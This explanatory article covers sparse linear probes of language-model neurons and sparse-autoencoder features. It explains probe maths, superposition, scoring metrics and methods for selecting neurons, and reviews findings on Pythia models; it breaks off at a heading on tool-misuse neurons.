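# Sparse, interpretable probes of neural networks, and whether they track causes

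## What is a probe, and what makes one sparse?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. The property, which researchers call a concept, is something people have a name for, such as "this text is French" or "this verb is in the past tense". Researchers use probes because a network's output reveals only part of the information in its internal numbers. A sparse probe may use only a handful of the thousands of numbers available, so that a person can look at each one and see what the prediction is based on. Most of the debate about such probes is over whether a correct prediction shows that the network relies on what the probe detects, or only that what the probe detects is correlated with the concept.

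### One sentence through a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind current AI assistants, splits a sentence such as "Le chat dort" ("the cat is sleeping") into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. In the 200-million-parameter model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, the list has 1,280 entries. This list is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

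A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "dort" can come to hold something about "chat". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. With a normalisation step left out, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

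Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus everything the earlier layers have added. The survey credits this description to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Inside the MLP there is a second, longer vector:

a = σ(W₁h′ + b₁), and MLP(h′) = W₂a + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the residual stream to a vector with many more coordinates. The function σ then acts on each coordinate separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of a are the neurons, and a neuron's value here means its value after σ. "Activation" refers to any of these quantities, whether a single number or the whole vector at one layer. For the token "dort" at layer 10, a researcher can save the residual stream or the neuron values and train a probe on either.

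### The linear probe

The standard probe is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here h is the activation vector, w holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. A probe on a stream of 1,280 coordinates learns 1,281 numbers.

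To train the probe, a researcher runs a set of French and non-French texts through the model, saves the activations, labels them, and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels. The model's weights don't change. The researcher then tests the probe on texts that weren't used in training. If the concept belongs to a whole text rather than one token, the researcher can average the activations over the tokens, but the average no longer separates a response to French in general from a response to French nouns.

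In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name "probe" and fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image networks. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained "diagnostic classifiers" on a network that solved nested sums, to find out which intermediate results it tracked.

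Both groups deliberately kept the classifier linear. A probe with layers of its own might compute the answer itself, and Hupkes and colleagues wanted one that only reads out what is already there. A linear probe therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, rather than how much information the layer contains. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error was 99 per cent on the raw pixels and 31 per cent at the last block that Alain and Bengio measured. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels lacked, so the error fell because the network had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use.

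### At most k weights

A dense probe may put weight on every coordinate, while a sparse probe uses the same formula but allows at most k entries of w to differ from zero. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to look for more than 100 concepts in the neurons of seven language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. At k = 1, the probe is one neuron and a threshold. At k = 5, there are five neurons to inspect, though finding the best five is a hard search problem.

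Gurnee and colleagues also hope that a probe with so little capacity gives a more reliable sign that the model represents a concept and uses it. A probe with fewer free weights is less able to memorise chance patterns in its training data, but we can't tell from the number of weights whether the model uses the concept.

A short list of coordinates is useful only if each coordinate means something by itself, and in theory the coordinates of the residual stream need not. Every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices of learned weights. Rotating the whole stream and folding the opposite rotation into those matrices would give a model with identical outputs but entirely different coordinates. Suppose a stream has two dimensions and the direction for French is (1, 0), so that a probe needs one coordinate. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the same direction is (0.71,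 0.71), and the probe needs both. In 1,280 dimensions, an arbitrary direction puts roughly 1/√1280 of its length, or about 3 per cent, on each coordinate, so a probe with k = 5 would capture only a small part of it.

The nonlinearity in the MLP removes this freedom. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the vector 45 degrees counterclockwise, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The axes now affect the computation, so training somewhat favors lining concepts up with them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for axes in such a basis.

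Real residual streams do not fully fit the rotation argument. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. In 2023 experiments, Elhage and colleagues ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found that rounding error was an unlikely one. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one weight at a time. Models that they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the alignment with the axes looks like a by-product of training. It gives little reason to expect a single residual coordinate to represent a concept.

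### Superposition, and a learned set of coordinates

Neurons often don't match concepts one to one, even though they form a privileged basis. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

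The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In n dimensions only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these extra directions if it can tolerate some overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows this happening in networks small enough to draw. Each network had to compress five input properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

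This packing causes interference between properties. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a property at full strength also produces a false signal of 0.31 on each neighbouring direction. The packing is worthwhile only when properties are sparse, because rare properties seldom occur together and a nonlinearity can filter out part of the false signal.

A sparse probe may therefore need more than one neuron, even where the model represents the concept well. For example, one neuron might respond to French and to HTTP requests, and another to French and to Korean. Either alone would give many false alarms, but together they pick out French. Gurnee and colleagues found such combinations in the early layers of their models, including one for the phrase "social security".

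Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since such neurons can also arise in a network large enough to give every concept its own neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better coordinates by learning them. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

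z = ReLU(Eh + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of z are their activations on the given input. One column with its activation makes up an SAE feature. There are usually several times as many features as dimensions in h, so the dictionary is not a basis in the strict mathematical sense. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over a large collection of activations. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero, with λ setting how hard. Counting the active features would be more direct, but a count gives training no slope to follow. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink z, lengthen the columns to match, and lower the penalty with no real gain in sparsity.

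Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's summary of the work reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. A sparse probe can take z as its input in place of the neurons:

p = sigmoid(v·z + b), with at most k nonzero entries in v

"Sparse" has two meanings here: an SAE limits how many features are active on any one input, while a sparse probe limits how many features the classifier can use across all inputs. Researchers can also fit an SAE to the residual stream, where the raw coordinates mean little, so that a sparse probe can select from the SAE's features instead. However, the SAE's dictionary is only an approximation, and the evidence on whether it improves probes is mixed.

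### How to score a probe

Suppose a probe for French runs on 1,000 texts, of which 100 are French, and flags any text where p exceeds 0.5. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Flagged as French | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| French (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Not French (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

Accuracy is 93.5 per cent, but a probe that never flagged a text would score 90 per cent. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80/125, or 0.64. Recall, the share of French texts that the probe flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.71 here, and it is low whenever precision or recall is low.

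Gurnee and colleagues score probes mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall. They also look at precision and recall separately to interpret the neurons a probe uses. A neuron with high recall but low precision may be polysemantic or represent something broader than the concept, while one with high precision but low recall may represent something narrower, such as French nouns when the concept is French text.

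Unlike all these figures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random French text above a random non-French one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If three French texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two non-French texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the French text scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.67.

When a probe monitors a stream of mostly harmless text, it can have a good AUC and still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. The false-positive rate in the table is 45/900, or 5 per cent. If that rate and the recall of 0.80 stay the same but only 100 texts in 100,000 are French, the probe catches 80 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so precision drops to under 2 per cent. People who build monitors therefore often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the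 probe flags, say, 1 per cent of the negatives, then measure what fraction of the positives it catches.

### Decodable, used, controllable

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison helps distinguish three claims that are easily confused.

A concept is *decodable* from a model's activations when a probe can predict it on new inputs. Similarly, the state of a boiler is decodable from the temperature of a heating pipe if a thermometer on the pipe reliably shows whether the boiler is on. High scores on the test set establish only that the concept is decodable, and a concept can be decodable even from an untrained network. On images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe's error fall from 8 to 2 per cent across the layers of a network with random weights.

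Hupkes and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from accurate probes, that the network computes the information the probe recovers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) rejects this inference, arguing that probes detect correlations and should be used only to suggest hypotheses about causes. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later computation.

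To learn whether the heating system *uses* the temperature of the pipe, one has to change that temperature, for example by packing the pipe in ice. If the boiler comes on, its controller depends on the temperature. If the boiler runs on a timer, the ice has no effect, even though the thermometer is just as accurate. Bending the thermometer's needle instead would prove nothing. The matching test in a model is ablation, in which the researcher removes a neuron, a feature or a direction from the activations during a run and looks for a change in the output. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because the model may have a backup, just as a heating system may have a second sensor.

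Even if the boiler responds to the ice, someone with ice and a hot-water bottle may not be able to hold the living room at 19 degrees. The controller might switch to a backup sensor, shut down with a fault code, or change the temperature of the tap water as well. Behaviour is *controllable* through the pipe only if a chosen change there produces the predicted change in the room and affects nothing else. Researchers usually test this in a model by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Successful steering also has limits. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that can push a language model towards or away from refusing requests, and caution that the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet found.

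## How are a few measurements chosen from thousands?

To build a sparse probe, a researcher picks at most k of the d measurements at a layer, where a measurement is either a neuron or an SAE feature. The goal is the subset on which a linear classifier does best:

minimise Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, w·aᵢ + b), with at most k nonzero entries in w

Here aᵢ holds the measurements for training example i, and yᵢ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The loss is small when w·aᵢ + b has the same sign as yᵢ and is far from zero.

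A computer can quickly fit the weights for any one subset. The difficulty is the number of ways to choose k measurements from d. A layer of the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues probed has 16,384 neurons, which allow about 10¹⁹ different sets of five. Trying them all at a million fits per second would take about 300,000 years. The problem is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as d and k grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

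### Scoring measurements one at a time

The simplest shortcut is to score each measurement by the difference between its class means and keep the k highest:

sⱼ = |mean of aⱼ over positive examples − mean of aⱼ over negative examples|

A neuron that averages 2.1 on French texts and 0.3 on other texts scores 1.8, the difference between the two averages. For a property with more than two values, such as grammatical case, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) adds up the differences over all pairs of values. The paper applies this score to multilingual BERT, an older language model that represents each word as 768 numbers, one per neuron. The top 100 neurons for distinguishing singular from plural in Spanish shared 70 with the top 100 in French, while two random selections would share about 13. Such an overlap would be very unlikely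 if the score mostly picked up patterns peculiar to one dataset.

The mean difference depends on the scale of a neuron's values. A neuron whose values are all ten times larger scores ten times higher, even if it separates the classes no better. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the difference between the means with the spread within each class.

Another score is mutual information, the number of bits that a measurement reveals about the label:

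I(y; aⱼ) = H(y) − H(y | aⱼ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and it equals 1 bit when the two classes are equally common. Suppose a neuron is active on 80 per cent of French texts and 10 per cent of the others. Once we know whether it is active, about 0.60 bits of uncertainty remain on average, so the mutual information is 0.40 bits. Mutual information can also detect a difference between classes whose means are equal. If a neuron's value is 0 or 4 equally often on French texts and always 2 on other texts, the mean difference is zero but the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe has only one threshold, so it can't make full use of such a neuron.

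### Where ranking fails

Both scores judge each measurement alone, so they ignore redundancy. Take three measurements that each vary within a class with a variance of 1. Their mean differences are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The noise in the first two, meaning the variation within a class, has a correlation of 0.95, while the noise in the third is independent. For two measurements with mean differences δ₁ and δ₂ and noise correlation ρ, the squared separation between the classes is

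D² = (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier has accuracy Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Measurements used | Squared separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.00 | 69.1% |
| First and second | 1.03 | 69.4% |
| Second and third | 1.06 | 69.7% |
| First and third | 1.25 | 71.2% |

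Ranking by mean difference selects the first two measurements, the worst of the three possible pairs. The second repeats nearly everything in the first, including its errors, so it adds almost nothing. The third is much weaker, but its errors are different, so pairing it with either of the others works better.

Correlated noise can also make an apparently useless measurement useful. If the second measurement's mean difference is changed to 0 and its correlation with the first stays at 0.95, it carries no information about the class by itself, so a ranking by mean difference would put it last. But a probe can use it to subtract most of the noise from the first measurement, which raises the pair's squared separation to 10.3 and the accuracy to about 95 per cent.

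### Weights from a joint fit

One way to take redundancy into account is to train a probe on all the measurements together and rank them by the size of their weights. An L1 penalty, like the one in SAE training, keeps most of the weights at zero:

minimise Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·aᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

In the three-measurement example, the best weights without a penalty are 1.49, −0.51 and 0.50, so ranking by absolute weight still narrowly picks the first two. A moderate penalty corrects this mistake by reducing the second measurement's weight to zero, because that measurement adds so little to the first. This sensitivity is a general weakness of ranking by weights. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, warn that such rankings depend on the correlations between measurements, their variances and the penalty.

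L1 penalties also tend to select too many measurements. In *Sparse Classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017) generated artificial data with 1,000 features, 30 of which determined the labels. Given enough data, the L1 method found all 30 but kept adding irrelevant ones, while an exact search selected only the 30. On gene data from 1,145 lung cancer patients, the L1 method used 171 genes to tell two tumour types apart, with an AUC of 0.987. The exact search used 50 genes and reached 0.982.

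Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced to probing, repeats the joint fit while shrinking k. They train a probe on a large set of neurons, keep those with the largest weights, and retrain on those, following a fixed schedule, for example from 256 neurons down to one. The penalty combines the L1 term with one on squared weights. If two neurons duplicate each other and one is dropped, the next round can give the other more weight. However, a neuron dropped by mistake in an early round never returns. One run yields a probe for every k on the schedule, which is convenient for plotting accuracy against sparsity.

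### Proving that a subset is the best

Optimal sparse probing applies the exact search of Bertsimas and colleagues to neurons. Write a subset as a list s of zeros and ones, with a one for each selected measurement. Let c(s) be the lowest training cost that a probe on that subset can reach, where the cost is the loss plus a penalty on squared weights. Bertsimas and colleagues extend c to fractional values of s and prove that the result is convex, or bowl-shaped. A convex function never dips below its tangent planes, so fitting a probe to a single subset s₁ gives a lower limit on the cost of every other subset:

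c(s) ≥ c(s₁) + g₁·(s − s₁)

The vector g₁ contains one slope per measurement:

g₁ⱼ = −(γ/2) (Σᵢ αᵢaᵢⱼ)²

Here γ is larger when the penalty is weaker, and αᵢ indicates how strongly training example i influences the current fit. Examples that the current probe gets wrong have a large influence. A measurement has a steep slope when it correlates with those errors, so adding it could lower the training objective a lot.

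The search starts from a guessed subset, usually the L1 solution. The program fits a probe to that subset and records the tangent plane, which gives a lower bound on the loss of every other subset. It then picks the subset with the lowest bound, fits a probe to it, and adds another plane. Each plane is a "cut" that can rule out many subsets without fitting probes to them. For example, if the best probe so far has a loss of 40 and the planes show that every subset without neuron 7 has a loss of at least 42, the program can ignore all of those subsets. The search ends when the lowest bound equals the loss of the best probe found. In tests by Bertsimas and colleagues, the program found the best subset quickly and spent much of its time proving that no other subset was better.

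The proof of optimality applies only to a restricted problem. To keep the search manageable, Gurnee and colleagues considered only the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, which cuts the number of possible sets of five to about two million. This filter would exclude a noise-cancelling measurement like the one above. They also stopped the solver after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger k. When the solver finishes, the chosen subset is the best that can be drawn from those 50 neurons, on the training data, for one strength of penalty.

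### A fresh fit, and a comparison of methods

After any of these methods has picked the k measurements, Gurnee and colleagues train a new logistic regression probe on them alone. Mean differences and mutual information don't provide usable weights, and a larger probe's weights were fitted for use with all of its measurements. Suppose two duplicate neurons both have the value 1 on French texts and 0 elsewhere, and a dense probe gives each a weight of 2, with a constant b = −3. On a French text the sum is 1 and the estimated probability is 0.73. If we delete one neuron but keep the other's weight and b unchanged, the sum falls to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the probe misses every French text. Retraining on the remaining neuron would fix this by changing its weight and b.

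The same two steps work for SAE features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) ranks the features by mean difference, keeps the top 16 or 128, and fits a new L1-penalised probe on those.

Researchers must also score the final probe on data not used in the selection. If 10,000 measurements are pure noise with variance 1, the largest difference in means between 50 positive and 50 negative examples will be around 0.8 by chance. That is nearly as large as the difference for the second real measurement in the example above. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use three separate datasets: one to fit the probe, one to choose the coordinates and one to report the result.

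Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing neurons, using the best layer for each combination of model and concept. The scores are average F1 on held-out data.

| Method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
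| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference does about as well as any other method at k = 1, where redundancy can't matter. At k = 8, the two methods that consider neurons jointly lead by only one or two points. Redundancy therefore seems to reduce performance little in practice, at least for these concepts and when all the methods choose from at most 1,024 neurons per layer, preselected by mean difference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then an exact search to improve and check the choice.

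None of these methods produces a complete list of the neurons that respond to a concept. If two neurons carry the same information, a good sparse probe leaves one out. To find the rest, a researcher has to remove the selected neurons and search again.

### Good classifiers and bad rankings

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use the term intrinsic probing for work that asks where in a representation the information is, as well as whether a probe can extract it. One natural method, greedy selection, starts with the best single coordinate and then repeatedly adds the one that helps most. This finds the right pair in the three-measurement example, but choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates this way requires training about 38,000 probes for a single grammatical property.

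Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of the property, such as past tense, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the word vectors, with a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ. To get the probe for a subset of coordinates, they keep the matching entries of μᵥ and the matching rows and columns of Σᵥ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u)

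Across 36 languages, about 35 of BERT's coordinates were enough to capture most of what the probe could extract about a property. For fastText, an older system that gives each word a single vector regardless of context, about 10 were enough. These small numbers are somewhat surprising because these are coordinates of word vectors, not MLP neurons, and there is little reason to expect such coordinates to match concepts.

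The figures depend on the Gaussian assumption, which the data often violate. The estimated information began to fall after a certain number of coordinates, even though extra coordinates can't remove information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) replaces the Gaussians with a classifier whose parameters are shared across all subsets. The Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate with around 10 coordinates, but the newer probes were far better with many.

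Antverg and Belinkov object to the common practice of judging a ranking by the accuracy of the probe that produced it. Accuracy also depends on how strong the classifier is, so it can be high for badly chosen coordinates or low for good ones. To separate the quality of the ranking from that of the classifier, they gave a linear classifier and the Gaussian one the same seven rankings: one from each classifier, one by mean difference, the reverse of each of these three, and a random order. They tested every combination in 156 settings, each consisting of a language, a grammatical property and a layer.

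In almost half of the settings, all the proper rankings beat the random order and the random order beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even worst-first coordinates than the linear classifier did with its own best-first ranking. Sometimes the reverse happened, because the coordinates didn't fit the Gaussian assumption. The Gaussian classifier also appeared to memorise individual words, which helps with properties such as part of speech, where a few pronouns and articles make up much of the data. With small sets of coordinates, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

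The rankings had some value, since each classifier usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse. But a fair comparison of two rankings requires the same classifier for both. Gurnee and colleagues argue that optimal sparse probing answers the objection, because the subset it finds is provably the best for its classifier. They are right within the limits of the proof, but a different kind of classifier might do better with different neurons.

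### From many tokens to one score

A text of 200 tokens has 200 activation vectors at each layer, and a probe for the whole text has to reduce them to one score. This choice, called pooling, affects which measurements look useful. Let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be the score at token t of T tokens. The common options are

last token: s_T

mean: (s₁ + … + s_T)/T

max: the largest of s₁, …, s_T

Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token because the language models they study read from left to right, so only that token's activation can reflect the whole text. But the model may no longer hold the information there. Mean pooling suits properties that run through a whole text, such as its language, but it dilutes brief signals. If one token in 100 scores 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −0.94. Max pooling would return 5, but it is prone to false alarms in long texts. If each harmless token has an independent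 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens has a 63 per cent chance of crossing it.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the largest value of each coordinate separately and then applying the probe, as in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). The two versions can give very different scores. With weights of (1, 1) and no constant, tokens at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both score 3, but the coordinate-wise maximum is (3, 3), a vector that matches neither token and scores 6. The order makes no difference for mean pooling, because the average of linear scores equals the score of the average vector.

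No option is best in every case. In that study, which probed for environmental, social and governance content, the last token did best on the environmental task and max pooling did best on the other two. By contrast, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that max pooling did worse than the last token in every comparison. But its probe directions came from last-token activations and were then applied to every token during testing. The result therefore shows the risk of fitting a probe one way and scoring it another, and is not evidence against max pooling itself.

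Some probes use a compromise. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes one that averages the scores over a sliding window and takes the highest average, so that a single odd token counts for less. It also includes an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a version with several sets of learned weights. In its simplest form the score is

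Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)(v·hₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·hₜ)

where training sets both q, which determines the weight of each token, and v, which determines its score.

### What the negative examples rule out

All of these methods look for measurements that separate the positive examples from the negative ones, so the negatives determine which concept the probe detects. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for whether a name belongs to a politician. Three kinds of neuron might seem to do the job:

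| Neuron responds to | Politicians' names | Other people's names | "The Democratic Party" | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any person | yes | yes | no | no |
| Anything political | yes | no | yes | no |
| Politicians only | yes | no | no | no |

If the negatives are random tokens, all three neurons look nearly perfect, because random tokens seldom name a person or a party. If the negatives are the names of other people, the person neuron fails but the neuron for politics in general still passes. Only negatives that include both other people and political phrases single out the third neuron. A larger dataset with the same kind of negatives wouldn't help, and neither would a better search algorithm.

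Good negatives therefore share as much as possible with the positives except the concept. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models for two-word phrases such as "social security". The positives were 2,000 texts ending in the phrase. The negatives were 4,000 texts with the same first word and a different second word, and 4,000 with the same second word and a different first. For verb tense, the negatives were other verbs. For the numerators of fractions in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, half the negatives were denominators and half were random tokens.

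Even a sensible set of negative examples can miss a rare kind of false positive. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for the titles of scientific papers, using random other tokens as negatives, one neuron had an F1 above 0.95. But titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to lower the score.

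## What have sparse probes found in individual neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues set the pattern for this work in 2023, when they searched the neurons of the seven Pythia models for individual concepts. The research group EleutherAI trained these models on the same text in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. The smallest has 12,288 neurons in 6 layers and the largest has 524,288 in 32. The concepts came from ten groups, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word phrases, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each concept and layer, the researchers trained probes on k neurons, with k falling from 256 to 1. They then looked at how quickly the best layer's score dropped as k shrank.

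### Phrases in the early layers

A model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something that neither word means alone, so some part of the network has to recognise the pair. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such phrases and found many single neurons that separated a phrase almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases.

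A group of these polysemantic neurons can still identify one phrase. Suppose three neurons each have the value 1 on "social security" and on hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their sum is 3 on "social security" and at most 1 on anything else, so a threshold of 2 separates "social security" from the rest. Some real neurons respond more strongly to another phrase than to "social security", but the sum of three neurons in one early layer still separated that phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations that the researchers observed.

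Phrases suit this scheme because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so signals from different phrases can't add up to a false positive. The language of a text is a harder case because it coexists with many other properties and the evidence for it builds up gradually.

Two further observations support the interpretation. Single neurons predicted the phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did, which suggests that the directions of individual neurons matter here. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. A simple mathematical model of superposition predicts this combination, which keeps a neuron inactive unless the evidence is strong. Gurnee and colleagues accept that something else could explain the weights. Their claim that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons also rests on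 an estimate of how many names and phrases a model must recognise, since nobody has counted them inside the network.

### Context neurons in the middle layers

The middle layers contain neurons that seem to respond to one kind of text, such as French, code in the language Go, or documents from the US patent office. The researchers found them by averaging activations over whole texts, then recorded the activation on every token to check that a "French" neuron didn't respond only to French nouns. Such neurons can help tell identical tokens apart. For example, many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model is active on that word only in Go.

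These neurons match human concepts only approximately. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments. The language data came entirely from the European Parliament, so differences in style between the texts may have helped the probes too. Gurnee and colleagues think each of these neurons has a single role, but they say they can't prove it, because that would require a precise definition of "French" and a search through billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

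To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set one neuron to zero on every token and measured the loss, which is higher when the model predicts the next token worse. Removing a French neuron from the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent.

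The effect shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 43-fold. Redundancy is a natural explanation, because the larger model may have other neurons that signal French or may recover the language directly from the surrounding words. But the larger model might also depend less on any explicit signal for French. Removing one neuron at a time can't distinguish these cases. If several neurons back each other up, removing them together should do more damage than the total from removing each one separately.

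Probes also found individual neurons that indicate a person's gender and occupation, and whether the person is alive, but removing these neurons one at a time hardly affected the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that either other neurons compensate, or an earlier layer has already computed the fact and these neurons merely respond to it. In the second case, the neurons would indicate the fact accurately but have little influence on the answer.

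### More neurons, and sometimes less sparsity

On average, larger models need fewer neurons per concept. This held for programming languages and facts about people. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and two-word phrases changed little with model size, and for some simple properties of the text, the smallest models needed the fewest.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two processes that have opposite effects on how many neurons a probe needs as models grow. Larger models learn rarer concepts, and some of these get their own neuron only once the model is big enough. But a larger model can also split a concept into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting online. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons instead of one,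 even though the larger model represents the text in more detail.

Some concepts weren't sparse at any size. The researchers hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron using a set of true and false statements, but small probes did poorly. Accuracy kept rising until k reached about 1,024, where it was 90 per cent in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected something like an unexpected ending, which false statements usually have.

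### What a good score can hide

When three neurons together predict a concept well but the best single neuron does poorly, the cause may be superposition, or it may be composition, in which the model builds the concept out of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. If half of the people in a dataset are alive, half are women and a tenth play soccer, all independently, only a quarter of the people picked out by the soccer neuron fit the concept. Combining all three neurons can eliminate these errors. Each neuron in a composition has a clear meaning, unlike the neurons in the "social security" group, which each respond to a jumble of phrases.

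A concept can also be a union of narrower ones. "Athlete" might be covered by one neuron for baseball players, another for basketball players and so on. This case is easier to recognise because only one of the neurons is active for any given athlete, while neurons in superposition are active together on the phrase they share. Checking whether neurons are active together doesn't distinguish superposition from the case of the living female soccer player, where all three neurons are also active together. Researchers therefore can't tell from a sparse probe's score which arrangement the model uses, and have to find out what else activates each neuron.

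Looking only at the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of training text fell on part of a German word beginning "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron was about German. Averaging a neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary gives a fairer view. When Gurnee and colleagues did this for their athlete neurons, they found that most responded to anything connected with a sport, and that the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

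A high F1 score can also mislead. One neuron looked like a nearly perfect detector of paper titles when researchers compared its activation distributions, but counting its activations showed that it also responded to section headings.

### Neurons that predict tool misuse

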